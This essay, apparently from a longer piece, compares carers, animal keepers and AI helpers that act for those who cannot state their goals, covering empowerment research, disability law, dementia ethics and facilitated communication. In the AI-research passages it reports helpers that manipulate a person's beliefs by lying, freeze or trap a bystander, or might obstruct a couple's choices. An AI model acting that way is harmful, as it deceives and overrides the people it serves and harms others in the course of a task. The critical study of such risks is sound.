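These were early experiments in very simple worlds. In the foraging and tag games, the researchers also calculated the leader's choice directly from the program that controlled it, so the helpers didn't have to learn how the leader behaved by watching it. The helpers didn't know the leader's goal, but their training relied on knowing exactly how likely it was to make each move, which nobody knows about an octopus.

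The helper that blocked the dead end also shows a problem with the measure. An octopus with a strong favourite among four dens has an entropic choice of only 0.24 bits. If the harbour staff ruined that den, the octopus might spread its visits evenly over the other three, and its entropic choice would rise to about 1.58 bits. Yet it would be worse off, having lost its favourite den. Counting the dens would avoid this mistake but lead to another, because five new dens under a floodlight would add as much to the count as five dark ones.

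### Counting what a creature can bring about

A jellyfish that drifts with the current may end up in many different places without controlling which. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which counts only the differences an agent can make by its own actions. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, and the jellyfish has close to none.

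In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues found a way to train helpers on a version of this measure in more complicated settings. Their version, effective empowerment, measures how much a person's actual choices affect what happens later, rather than how much the best possible choices would. They compare a helper trained this way to a good parent, who enables a child to make decisions that matter instead of prescribing the best outcome for her.

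They also proved that this can benefit the person:

√E ≤ (β/*e*) × J

E is effective empowerment, β is the reliability term from the careless-choice formula, *e* is about 2.718, and J is how well the person does on average over all the goals they might have. For a given β, a helper that raises E therefore raises the lowest value J can take. The proof assumes that the helper looks far enough ahead, that the person can eventually reach any state, and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states.

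Real creatures are more likely to have some goals than others, but the proof treats all goals as equally likely. An octopus, for example, is far more likely to want a dark den than to want to hover a metre above the seabed. J is also an average, so a helper could raise it by making many unlikely goals easier and the creature's actual goal harder.

In the experiments, one program played a person trying to reach a goal past blocks that the helper could move. With two blocks, the new method ended up doing about as well as an earlier one based on empowerment, and with five, seven or ten it did much better. The experiments also used Overcooked, a game about preparing meals in a shared kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, the team with the new helper scored 91, compared with 69 for a team whose helper acted at random and 39 for one whose helper tried to infer the cook's goals. In another kitchen, the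 new helper followed the cook's lead without inferring what the cook was making. It waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although a different pot was nearly full.

Myers and colleagues tested their helper only on simulated people, and it has to be able to see what the person does. They also warn that a helper trying to keep a couple's options open might try to stop them from having a child, because parents can't travel as freely. An octopus that walls herself in to brood her eggs is also limiting her options, and a helper that kept knocking down the wall would widen them without doing her any good. To avoid this, the helper would have to tell a creature that is trapped from one that has settled. If the creature resisted having the wall knocked down, that would be good evidence that it had settled.

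*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants, which should sometimes let the programmer make the important decisions. The researchers trained assistants to do this on existing text, without asking anyone for feedback. A simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems was on average 192% higher with these assistants than with an ordinary one. The assistants achieved this without trying to work out what the programmer wanted, though a simulated programmer can't report whether it would rather have done the work differently.

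### Influence over the wrong things

A console that let an octopus reliably set the lamps on the quay to any of 1,024 patterns would give it 10 bits of empowerment. Four levers that bring a crab, a clam, a shell and an hour of darkness would give it only 2 bits, so a helper that maximised empowerment would choose the lamps.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a helper may prefer to give someone enormous influence over things that matter to none of their possible goals, even when it could enable them to achieve every one of those goals.

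They also consider measuring how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. This seems safer because the measure is high only when people with different goals end up in different situations, but it can be high even when none of them gets what they want. Suppose a drinks machine gives tea to everyone who presses the button for coffee, and coffee to everyone who presses the button for tea. Someone who knew about the fault could tell from each cup what the customer had wanted, though no customer would get it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that a helper can guarantee a benefit only if it measures whether people would achieve their goals.

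In simulations of random one-step worlds, the three measures tended to rise and fall together, but they agreed on which situation was best only about half the time.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes measuring a person's power by their ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For each goal, the helper estimates the chance that the person would achieve it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. It then squares these chances, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can achieve either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power, because 1² + 1² = 2. A 50% chance at each of four goals gives 0 bits, because the four squares add up to 1. Squaring the chances favours a few reliable options over a larger number of less certain ones.

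Heitzig and Potham argue that such a helper needs to know how the world works and how a person with any given goal would behave, but not what anyone actually wants. How people would behave matters because a door, for example, adds nothing to someone's power if they would never work out how to open it.

A helper can avoid guessing a creature's goal and still need a model of how the creature would pursue each possible goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a model a planner, and it rests on assumptions that behaviour doesn't supply. Those assumptions are fairly safe for people, since everyone knows roughly what a person who wants coffee will do. To apply the measure to the octopuses, the harbour staff would need to know how an octopus would act if it wanted company, or to play, or to get rid of a parasite.

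They would also need a list of possible goals. For people, Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the list from statistics about human goals, so that a helper needs no data on the particular person it is helping. Nobody has such statistics for octopuses. Someone would have to decide whether to include darkness, building and the pattern of lamps on the quay, and that takes some evaluative understanding. This is much easier than working out what one octopus wants at a given moment, because the list can include goals that turn out to be irrelevant. But if the list leaves out darkness, the helper has no reason to provide it.

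Measures of this kind can also encourage a helper to do things that many people would object to. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) lists manipulating people's beliefs and redistributing power between them among the possible side effects. For example, a helper could increase a nervous swimmer's power by lying to her that a river is shallow, if believing this would make her reach the far bank more often. The paper leaves open whether such effects are undesirable, since they would occur only when they increased people's power overall, but the swimmer might still object to the lie.

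### The crabs' point of view

Giving an octopus more places to ambush crabs increases its options but reduces the crabs' options. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using three programs on a five-by-five grid. A helper assisted a user while a bystander pursued its own goals. Boxes and walls blocked their paths, and the helper could move the boxes. The researchers checked whether the bystander's actions had less effect on what happened than when the helper acted at random.

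The experiment used 400 generated layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of helper. Each helper was trained either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and act on it. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence.

| What the helper could do | Helper maximises the user's empowerment | Helper infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
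| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The helpers harmed the bystander without trying to. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. Another never moved a box that trapped the bystander in a corner, because moving it wouldn't have helped the user.

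The difference in the last row is surprising because a helper that tries to find out what the user wants seems more considerate. Yang and colleagues suspect that this helper treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal and froze the bystander to stop them. The other helper assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. Understanding one creature better can make a helper more dangerous to others it doesn't care about.

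The researchers then trained a helper to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts where helping the user alone had reduced the bystander's influence. The bystander gained influence in 52% of them, and the rest showed no significant effect. But the user achieved its goals less often. Such a helper also needs to know what every bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic when there are many.

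Weighting everyone equally is itself a moral decision. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives more weight to those who have least power, so moving some power from a strong person to a weak one counts as an improvement. It also treats some losses to one person as so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. These rules are attractive for people, but if the harbour staff applied them to every animal on the seabed, they might have to side with the crabs. If they left the crabs out, they would need a reason, and no measure of power can determine who should count.

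### Building somewhere else

Staying away seems the obvious choice for a helper that doesn't trust itself with any of this. One participant in the 2023 exchange asked whether a well-meaning helper would ever have to do anything worse than leave the aliens alone. He wrote that if he was afraid of ruining their lives by giving them power or wisdom, he just wouldn't give them any.

Carlsmith gives a moral argument for often leaving others alone, which applies even to helpers who are confident in their own judgement. He thinks being nice involves giving some weight to what others want *because* they want it. If aliens don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, whatever one thinks of their way of life. He thinks a nice agent should respect certain boundaries within which others may do as they like, though he doesn't think it must adopt everyone's preferences as its own, since some people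 are sadists.

Carlsmith's examples are mostly neighbours. Jim watches bad television in a drunken haze, and Maria collects stamps. What Jim does in his own living room is his own business, even if someone might reasonably think he would enjoy Mozart more. Carlsmith calls a preference about what others do within their own sphere a "meddling preference". He then imagines kind, law-abiding people whose great passion is making paperclips, and who stack the boxes neatly in their gardens. He sees no more reason to stop them than to stop Maria.

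Carlsmith makes the case harder by imagining a human who wakes up in an alien civilisation and is strong enough to take it over. The aliens are peaceful and don't suffer, but they aren't very happy either, and they use all their resources to make paperclips. The human would much prefer a world with more fun in it. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that the human should mostly leave the aliens alone, and perhaps move to another planet, rather than convert their factories to make something better.

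The main advantage of this policy is that people can follow it without evaluative understanding. They can leave the paperclip makers in peace even if wanting paperclips makes no more sense to them than wanting a saucer of mud. The policy also protects the aliens from helpers who think they understand them but are wrong, as the Brambell Committee was about wire floors for hens.

Carlsmith cares how the aliens live. He thinks it would be a catastrophic waste if nearly all the resources anyone could ever reach went into paperclips, but he distinguishes competing for resources that nobody owns from taking what belongs to somebody else. He also thinks a nice agent should help others on their own terms when it can do so with little sacrifice. His view therefore allows the harbour staff to sink a few pots, as long as they don't pull the octopuses out of their old dens.

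The staff can't respect a boundary unless they know where it is. Carlsmith admits that this can be very hard, and asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory. The octopuses live in the shell heap but hunt well beyond it, so a quay that spared only the heap might starve them. A strong agent can also do harm from far away. Sea turtle hatchlings find the water by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon, and the lights of a seaside town can draw them inland, where they die. To leave the turtles alone, the town would have to switch off some lamps, and its residents would first have to know how hatchlings find the sea.

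Leaving a creature alone is safest when it was managing well before the helper arrived. If a parasite is killing the octopuses and the authority could easily remove it, staying away may harm them more than any clumsy attempt to feed them. Another participant in the 2023 exchange suggested strict non-intervention as a first approximation to kindness, but pointed out that creatures can come to harm without any interference. He thought the next task was to work out which kinds of outside influence are appropriate for a particular creature.

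### Harm inside the boundary

Carlsmith accepts that a boundary doesn't protect everything that happens behind it. Nobody may torture a child in his own living room, and other countries may sometimes cross a border to stop a genocide. He argues that intervening in such cases often prevents a worse violation of somebody else's boundaries. A father's right to run his household, for example, doesn't include a right to hurt his child, who has boundaries of her own.

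He contrasts the peaceful paperclip makers with the aliens in Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, who eat their own conscious, suffering children. The humans in the story decide to intervene by force, but they try to save the children while preserving as much of the aliens' culture as they can. The difference between the two species is that only the child-eaters' civilisation contains suffering, not that their tastes are more peculiar.

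Yudkowsky stipulates that the children suffer, but a real visitor would have to find out. Suppose human explorers see adult aliens tear open soft sacs and pull out small, writhing creatures. They might be watching a slaughter or a birth. If the explorers keep to their policy of leaving the aliens alone, they may let a massacre happen, but if they intervene, they may kill the young they meant to save. Evaluative understanding of what the adults value in the act wouldn't tell the explorers whether to intervene. They also need to know what happens to the small creatures next, and whether it hurts them.

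The small creatures' behaviour is some evidence of whether the adults are harming them. If they struggle whenever an adult comes near and swim away when they can, the explorers have more reason to suspect harm than if the creatures cling to the adults afterwards. But a child also struggles when a doctor sets her broken arm, so the explorers should find out whether the creatures recover and thrive. Even then, they would have only predictive understanding. To know how much is at stake, they need at least enough experiential understanding to judge whether these creatures feel anything.

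The harbour authority faces a smaller version of the same problem. When its divers see one octopus gripping another, they may mistake mating for an attack. They may also be seeing a real attack, since octopuses sometimes kill and eat each other. Even so, few people would want the divers to police the colony. An octopus that eats its neighbour isn't responsible for its actions as an adult human is, and the divers could hardly protect every octopus without moving them all into tanks. The divers would then have to feed the animals, choose their companions and decide when to turn off the lights.

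## How do carers act for people who cannot say what they want?

The harbour staff have hardly anyone to learn from, but many carers already act for people who can't say what they want. Some of these people have had a severe intellectual disability all their lives, and others have dementia or a brain injury. They have the same standing as anyone else, and much of the law on their care exists because others forgot this. When this section compares their carers with an octopus keeper, it is comparing only the helpers, not the people in care with the octopus.

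Suppose Ruth is 34, has a profound intellectual disability and doesn't use words. Food sometimes goes into her lungs, which has given her pneumonia twice, and her doctor recommends feeding her through a tube into her stomach. But Ruth loves eating. She leans forward when she smells custard and hums the whole time she eats it.

### Her interests or her will

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires people who decide for Ruth to act in her best interests. They must consider her wishes, feelings and values, and consult people who know her, but they may conclude that her safety matters more. Judges sometimes give wishes great weight. In 2015, doctors asked a court for permission to amputate the badly infected leg of a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness. He would soon die without the operation, but he didn't want it. The judge visited him in hospital and decided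 that operating against his will would not be in his best interests.

In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says countries should stop using the best-interests standard for adults. The committee monitors the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, and the comment interprets the convention's Article 12, on equal recognition before the law. It says carers should find out what the person wants, with whatever support that takes. If they still can't after significant efforts, they should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

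Ruth's carers would then have to ask what *she* would want, and the committee insists that people have a right to take risks and make mistakes. The two standards lead to different decisions if her carers are confident that she would rather go on eating and her doctor is right that she would be better off with the tube.

The committee also objects to testing people's mental capacity and taking decisions away from those who fail, partly because this assumes that the inner workings of someone's mind can be assessed accurately. But anyone who interprets Ruth's will also has to make claims about her mind. The committee could answer that she doesn't lose a legal right when her interpreters misjudge her will, but she may still be given a tube she would have hated.

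Few countries have gone as far as the committee wants. Under Ireland's law, in force since 2023, helpers must follow a person's past and present will and preferences as far as practicable. Australia ratified the convention but declared that it would still allow others to decide for someone as a last resort. The committee wants substitute decision-making abolished. In a correction to its comment, it clarified that a system counts as substitute decision-making if it has any one of three features, one of which is taking away a person's legal capacity for even a single decision.

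### Reading custard and tubes

*Assumptions of Decision-Making Capacity* (2016) reports on five people with severe or profound intellectual disability and the people who supported them. The five expressed preferences through movements, sounds, muscle tone, facial expressions, eye movements and changes in their breathing. Many people with such disabilities seem unaware that what they do can affect others, so they may not be trying to communicate. To respond to a preference, a supporter had to notice the signal, decide what it meant and act on it, and doing only one or two of these was not enough.

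Ruth's carers remember that she once pulled out a feeding tube that a hospital had put through her nose. One carer thinks she was protesting at losing her meals, while another thinks the tube hurt. They could check whether she also pulls at plasters and oxygen masks, and ask her sister how she behaved at other times when she couldn't eat. If she leaves everything else alone, and pulled at the tube mainly when other patients were eating, the first carer is probably right.

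That still wouldn't show what Ruth would choose if she knew that custard could give her pneumonia. Eilionóir Flynn and Anna Arstein-Kerslake, whose work influenced the UN comment, accept that it may be impossible to know what a person wants in a particular decision. They think supporters should then go by what they know of the person's general values and wishes, even if they have to imagine what she would want. Ruth's carers know that she puts up with a lot of discomfort for food and company. They have to decide how much weight she would give to a risk she has never understood, much as an owner does when having a dog vaccinated.

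Several critics think this gives supporters too much power. Lucy Series doubts that claiming to know a person's true will better than they do is a stronger justification for coercing them than appealing to their best interests. Adrian Ward warned in 2011 that a decision could reflect the supporter's values while "masquerading as the supported decision of the adult". Mary Donnelly objects that the standard fails to account for the things we cannot know about another person.

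Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, replies that these critics and their opponents both wrongly assume that the best interpretation is simply the most accurate one, as if a person's preferences were already there for someone to find. In his example, Huizi isn't sure what he wants to eat. Zhuangzi remarks that they haven't had fish for a long time, and Huizi says that fish would be perfect. Huizi came to want fish during the conversation, rather than secretly wanting it all along.

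Carers can also change what someone wants for the worse. Skowron imagines a controlling carer who asks "are you really sure?" every time someone tries to do something independently, but at no other time. After some years the person may no longer want independence, and a carer who said so would be right. Skowron therefore thinks we should judge how supporters interpret a person's wishes against the rights in the convention as well as the truth.

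This deals with the controlling carer better than a test of accuracy does, because it counts the questions themselves as part of the wrong. It helps less with the tube, because Ruth's carers could treat her impeccably, offer her new foods and watch her closely for months, and still not know what she would say about pneumonia. Donnelly's objection seems right about decisions like this one. A carer who admits that she is weighing Ruth's pleasure against the risk is at least honest that the judgement is her own.

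### When contentment counts as consent

A 2026 ruling by the UK Supreme Court gives apparent contentment much more legal weight. Under the court's 2014 *Cheshire West* decision, the state was depriving people of their liberty if they lacked the capacity to agree to their care, were under continuous supervision and control, and weren't free to leave. This applied even if they seemed happy, and it entitled them to safeguards such as independent reviews.

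On 2 June 2026 seven judges unanimously overruled that decision. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) explain in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland’s Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that people who lack legal capacity can now give valid consent to their confinement if they are aware of their surroundings, have a basic understanding of their living arrangements and show that they accept those arrangements. The court distinguished this consent from the kind that waives a right, so it is close to what Pepper and Healey call assent in a dog.

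The judges considered two sisters from the 2014 case, known as MIG and MEG. MIG lived in an ordinary family-style placement and MEG in a small residential home. Both seemed happy, and the court now said that neither had been deprived of her liberty. MEG took tranquillisers and staff sometimes restrained her, but the court thought the drugs hadn't stopped her from forming a view and that her outbursts didn't undermine her consent.

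The court said that carers should give someone's compliance less weight if she is taking sedatives that could suppress her objections, and shouldn't infer consent if there is serious doubt about her attitude. Tacit consent also requires a realistic opportunity to object. Someone who has learned that objecting is useless, like Seligman and Maier's dogs, should therefore not be treated as consenting, but this safeguard works only if an assessor finds out about her history.

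The ruling respects people whose views the law used to disregard on this question. But under it, if staff think someone is content, she may lose the independent check that could have shown they were wrong. Three British charities, Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to The Justice Gap's *Supreme Court ruling ‘sets us back decades and removes safeguards…for disabled people’*. The court replied in effect that wanting to keep people under review was no reason to stretch the meaning of "deprivation of liberty", which may be good law but doesn't address the charities' worry.

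The worry is greatest for people who can express the least. The court held that someone who can't form a wish to leave, or express any view, isn't deprived of liberty, because nobody is preventing her from doing anything. If Ruth couldn't show contentment or distress, she would have no safeguards of this kind, although she would depend even more on her carers' judgement.

Judges have begun to apply the ruling. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) describes the case of AR, a 25-year-old man with a learning disability and autism. He will always need close supervision and will never be free to leave any home where he is safe. Judge Burrows decided that AR was not confined in the relevant sense, but warned that a highly restrictive home can look harmless because it has no bars on the windows and the staff use homely words. Mondaq's *DoLS Changes 2026*, a guide for care providers, advises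 them to ask for formal authorisation if in doubt, and not to treat compliance as consent.

### Margo then and now

Carers of someone with dementia often know what she used to want, which may conflict with what she seems to want now. In 1991 Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described visiting a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She seemed to enjoy her mystery novels, though her place in the book changed unpredictably from day to day, and she painted the same picture over and over. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

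In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still well, had signed instructions that if she developed Alzheimer's, nobody should treat her for any other life-threatening illness. Suppose she then gets pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, in enjoying things like a sandwich or a tune, from critical interests, in living a life one believes to be good. He thought people have a right to shape their lives by their own convictions, including any part they will live with dementia. In his view, Margo can no longer form such convictions, so the ones she had still govern. Treating her would therefore violate her autonomy. It would also be against her best interests, because it would prolong what she had judged to be a bad ending to her life. Dworkin admitted that we might still find it unforgivable to let such a happy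 woman die.

Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people have no such plan for their lives. They take things as they come, and would be glad to know they would be happy later. Margo also signed without knowing what dementia would be like for her, whereas a patient who refuses an operation today can ask questions first and change her mind. Dresser thought carers should protect Margo as she is now, a woman who enjoys her days and isn't asking to die.

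We can test Dworkin's view by reversing the case. Suppose Margo had demanded every possible treatment, and now screams whenever anyone brings a needle near her. Her convictions are just as much her own, but many people who would withhold the antibiotics in the original case would hesitate to hold her down for the needle. This suggests that her present experience matters to them too.

Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), thought that Dworkin and Dresser had both underestimated people with dementia. She argued that someone can value a thing without grasping her life as a whole or remembering it well. A person who values something, rather than just wanting it, thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and may feel proud or ashamed of how she does at it. One of Jaworska's examples, Dr B, had Alzheimer's and took part in a psychologist's research. He treated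 the research as serious scientific work and dismissed the games at his day centre as "filler". He couldn't have run the project himself, but carers could help him take part in it.

If Jaworska is right, Margo's carers need to find out whether she merely enjoys painting or cares about it. They could see whether she is upset when someone smudges a picture, or takes trouble to show them a good one. If she still values things, her values have changed, and Dworkin's reason for following the old ones is much weaker. But Jaworska's argument gives carers no reason to set aside the old values of someone who can no longer value things but still enjoys her lunch. For that, they have to rely on Dresser's argument, which is fairly strong, since a pleasant life seems worth saving whether or not the person reflects on it.

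The will-and-preferences standard doesn't settle the matter, because Margo has expressed her will twice. The UN committee strongly supports advance planning and says people should state in the document when it takes effect and when it stops. George Szmukler distinguishes a person's will, which rests on deep and stable values, from the preferences she currently expresses. On his reading, the document would probably take precedence. English law makes a valid advance refusal of treatment binding unless the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. A court would have to decide whether Margo's painting happily every morning is inconsistent with her refusal of treatment for pneumonia.

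In 2016, a Dutch doctor had to decide whether to act on the written instructions about euthanasia left by a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, who had since given mixed answers about whether she wanted to die. The doctor hid a sedative in the woman's coffee. The woman woke and moved while the doctor was giving her the lethal drug, and her family held her still. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that doctors may act on such instructions. Anyone who thinks a helper should stop when a person resists will find this very hard to accept, even if the woman didn't understand what she was resisting.

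### A hand on the arm

*Assumptions of Decision-Making Capacity* reports as a main finding that carers respond better to people they expect to have something to express, and it recommends that supporters start from a positive view of what people can do. But this expectation may also lead carers to see preferences that a person doesn't have.

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a person who doesn't speak while that person types. It spread quickly in the United States around 1990. People who had never used sentences seemed to be writing them, and many families and teachers were overjoyed.

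Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues tested facilitated communication at a centre in New York State where staff already used it, and published *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication* in 1993. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, on a website critical of the method, describes the test in detail. The 12 participants were autistic people who had all typed at least single words with help, and nine reportedly typed full sentences. The nine facilitators firmly believed in the method and cared about the people they worked with. The researchers expected to find at least some evidence that the method worked.

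The researchers showed pictures of everyday objects and asked each participant to name or describe them. In some trials, only the participant saw the picture, and typed either with the facilitator's help or without being touched. In the rest, the participant and the facilitator each saw a picture the other couldn't see, and the two pictures might be the same or different. Staff who didn't know the method judged the answers.

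In 180 trials, the researchers found no clear correct response to the participant's picture. When the participant and the facilitator had seen different pictures, the only correct answers named the facilitator's picture.

Defenders of the method object that autistic people may struggle to find words under pressure. That could explain a blank or a wrong answer, but not how someone typed the name of a picture that only the facilitator had seen. The participants also gave plenty of answers. They had all agreed to take part by typing with their facilitators, so the facilitators had probably given consent on their behalf without knowing it. The researchers had also asked parents and guardians for consent.

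The results show that the typed words weren't the participants' own, but not that the participants had nothing to say or couldn't understand the pictures. Other researchers ran blind tests, and many got the same result.

The facilitators weren't lying, and the results devastated them. Daniel Wegner and his colleagues later produced a similar effect in students by asking them to sense another person's answers through tiny finger movements. The students answered most easy questions correctly, even though the other person hadn't heard them. People can make small movements without noticing and feel that someone else made them.

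This is worse than misreading a slow loris. The loris really raised its arms, and viewers only misunderstood the gesture. A facilitator produces the signal she reads, so the more she and her partner type, the more evidence she seems to have. Knowing her partner well doesn't protect her from this mistake, because it helps her compose things he might plausibly say.

The mistake did great harm. In the early 1990s some facilitators typed accusations of sexual abuse, and the authorities took children from their families. In one such case in Maine, a specialist showed a teenager and her facilitator, Janyce Boynton, different pictures, and the typed answers matched the pictures Boynton saw. She gave up the method and has campaigned against it since. Even when nobody was accused, the facilitator was speaking in the participant's place, and people who believed the typing had less reason to look for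 what the participant himself was expressing.

Ruth's carers could make a milder form of the same mistake, even though they don't hold her hand. If one of them is sure that Ruth loves Bach, he may think she smiles whenever he puts it on. To check, they could film her with Bach playing, with pop music playing and in silence, then remove the sound and ask a colleague to judge when she looks happiest. Better still, they could give her a large button that plays the music only while she presses it.

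### What a carer has that a keeper lacks

Ruth's carers share a form of life with her. They know what toothache is, and what it is like to be left out at a party. When Ruth hums over her custard, they guess that she is enjoying it because they have spent their lives among people who hum when they are pleased. They could be wrong, since her disability may affect how she expresses things, but they have much more in common with her than the keeper has with an octopus that changes colour. Some people with similar conditions can also describe them, and others recover from a brain injury and say what they wanted at the time, whereas no octopus has ever given such an account.

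Because carers have so much in common with the people they care for, their mistakes are also easier to believe. The facilitators' sentences convinced people partly because a young man might well say such things. A keeper who made up a sentence for her octopus would at least know that it was her own.

Carers often know a person's past, too. Margo's family can say what she believed, and Ruth's sister has known her for 34 years. A dog's owner may know its habits just as well, but the dog has never told her how it wants to be treated when it is old. Her position is simpler than that of Margo's carers because she never has to choose between what the dog once asked for and what it seems to want now. But she also has no earlier instructions to guide her when the dog can no longer show her much.

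The keeper can't usefully apply the UN committee's standard. An interpretation of Ruth's will draws on her relationships, her memories and things she has cared about for years. The keeper would have to supply most of that herself, and Ward's worry that a helper's values can pass for someone else's would apply to almost everything she concluded.

The keeper can adapt the different-pictures test used on the facilitators. If she comes to believe that the octopus recognises her and is pleased to see her, she could have a colleague watch films of it without knowing who is approaching the tank. As with the facilitators, the test doesn't depend on knowing what the octopus is feeling, as long as the colleague can't see what the keeper hopes to find.

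## Is care without understanding still benevolence?

Suppose the octopus lives out its natural life in the keeper's tank, eating well and rarely blocking its door. The keeper gave it what it chose, stopped when it resisted and took no unfair advantage of it. A critic can accept that the keeper did the octopus good and still deny that she was benevolent. The critic says that benevolence means wanting another's good as *that other's* good, and the keeper never found out what is good for an octopus. Perhaps she cared only about running the tank well, or about an octopus that she had mostly imagined.

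How much she would have to understand to satisfy the critic depends on which philosophers the critic has been reading.

### A gift that nobody asked for

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant wrote that he could do good to others only by following their concepts of happiness, not his own. In *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, Baron and Fahmy explain that Kant's duty to help others is largely a duty to adopt their ends, as long as those ends aren't immoral. People decide for themselves what counts as part of their happiness. A helper may refuse to give them something she doesn't think will make them happy, unless they have a right to it, but she mustn't impose her own idea of happiness on them.

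Kant's helper needs to understand very little about the person she helps. If her neighbour is building a cathedral out of matchsticks, she only has to know that he wants more matchsticks, and she can find that out by asking. She doesn't have to see the point of the cathedral or imagine what building it is like. Kant was mainly worried about people who force their gifts on others. In the same passage he asks whether a man deserves to be called a benefactor if he takes away someone's freedom and then makes that person happy according to his own idea of happiness. A keeper who lets an octopus choose between two dens isn't forcing anything on it.

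Kant made exceptions for "young children and the insane". Baron and Fahmy explain that adults may promote ends a child doesn't yet have, such as being able to have a satisfying career, so that she can later set and pursue her own. The UN committee on disability would reject Kant's exception for the insane, because it wants carers to go by an adult's own will.

An octopus presumably has no concept of happiness for the keeper to follow. Kant thought that people owe nothing directly to animals, and that cruelty to them is wrong because it weakens people's sympathy for each other. If we extend his duty of beneficence to animals anyway, the octopus seems to belong with the exceptions, and the keeper has to rely on her own idea of its good. She would need much more understanding to help an octopus than to help a neighbour, who can tell her what he wants. She also can't justify her decisions as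 parents can, by saying that the child will grow up to make its own choices.

### In someone else's shoes

R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, connected understanding with concern much more closely. Rabinowicz (2009) sets out his argument in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* Hare thought that to imagine being in someone's position, we have to imagine having their body, character, beliefs and desires, and being in their circumstances. He held that anyone who fully knows what another person prefers will acquire an equally strong preference about what should happen to themselves if they were in that person's position. If a man says he knows how much his neighbour's toothache hurts, but wouldn't mind having the same toothache in the neighbour's place, Hare would say that he doesn't fully know how much it hurts.

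According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare thought that full knowledge of someone's situation requires representing it to ourselves so completely that we feel that person's preference as intensely as they do. The keeper can't do this for an octopus. But Hare's claim is about what follows from full knowledge, and it doesn't imply that people without it can't care.

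Full knowledge may not be enough to make someone care, either. In Rabinowicz's example, two students, John and Mary, are waiting for their lecturer, who would like to cycle to work. His preference has a strength of 4. John and Mary want him to drive because it is faster, and their preferences have strengths of 3 and 2. Their total of 5 exceeds his 4, so a utilitarian who adds up preferences would tell him to drive. Hare expected the lecturer to reach the same conclusion by imagining himself as each student.

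The lecturer would then have a preference of strength 3 against cycling *if he were John*, and one of strength 2 *if he were Mary*. But he isn't John or Mary, so cycling frustrates neither preference. He could understand his students perfectly and still keep them waiting without feeling any conflict.

Hare answered that a moral judgement has to apply in the same way whichever position one occupies. The lecturer can't learn that requirement by getting to know his students better. Even if he accepts it, he might compare his 4 with John's 3, then with Mary's 2, and cycle to work because his number is higher both times.

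Experiential understanding can help a benevolent person do good, but a cruel person can have it too. A torturer may know very well what his victim is feeling and use that knowledge to decide what to do next. Stephen Darwall similarly wrote in 1998 that empathy is compatible with cruelty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "identifying with" someone could mean imagining what it is like to be them or taking on their preferences. People's choices can show what they prefer just as well as their feelings can. The keeper can't imagine having eight arms, but if she has good evidence that the octopus prefers the dark, she can give that preference weight as though it were her own. She would need predictive understanding and some assumptions about which of the octopus's choices are mistakes.

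### A just and loving look

Simone Weil, a French philosopher, wrote in 1942 that loving our neighbour in the fullest sense means being able to ask him, "What are you going through?" Iris Murdoch took the idea of attention from her. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Murdoch describes a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law unpolished and tiresomely juvenile, but always behaves beautifully towards her. Later she suspects that she is being snobbish and jealous, looks again, and comes to see the young woman as refreshingly simple and spontaneous. Her behaviour doesn't change, but Murdoch thinks the woman has done something morally important, because just and loving attention to another person is part of loving them.

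Murdoch's example makes the critic's case more persuasive by showing how a helper could do everything right and still lack something. Most people would mind learning that a kind relative had secretly looked down on them for years. To see her daughter-in-law justly, the mother-in-law needs evaluative understanding, which means recognising what is good about a way of living she used to consider vulgar.

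She can do this partly because she and her daughter-in-law are both human. She already knows what spontaneity is and why people value it, and just has to stop calling it bad manners. The keeper has nothing like this to draw on.

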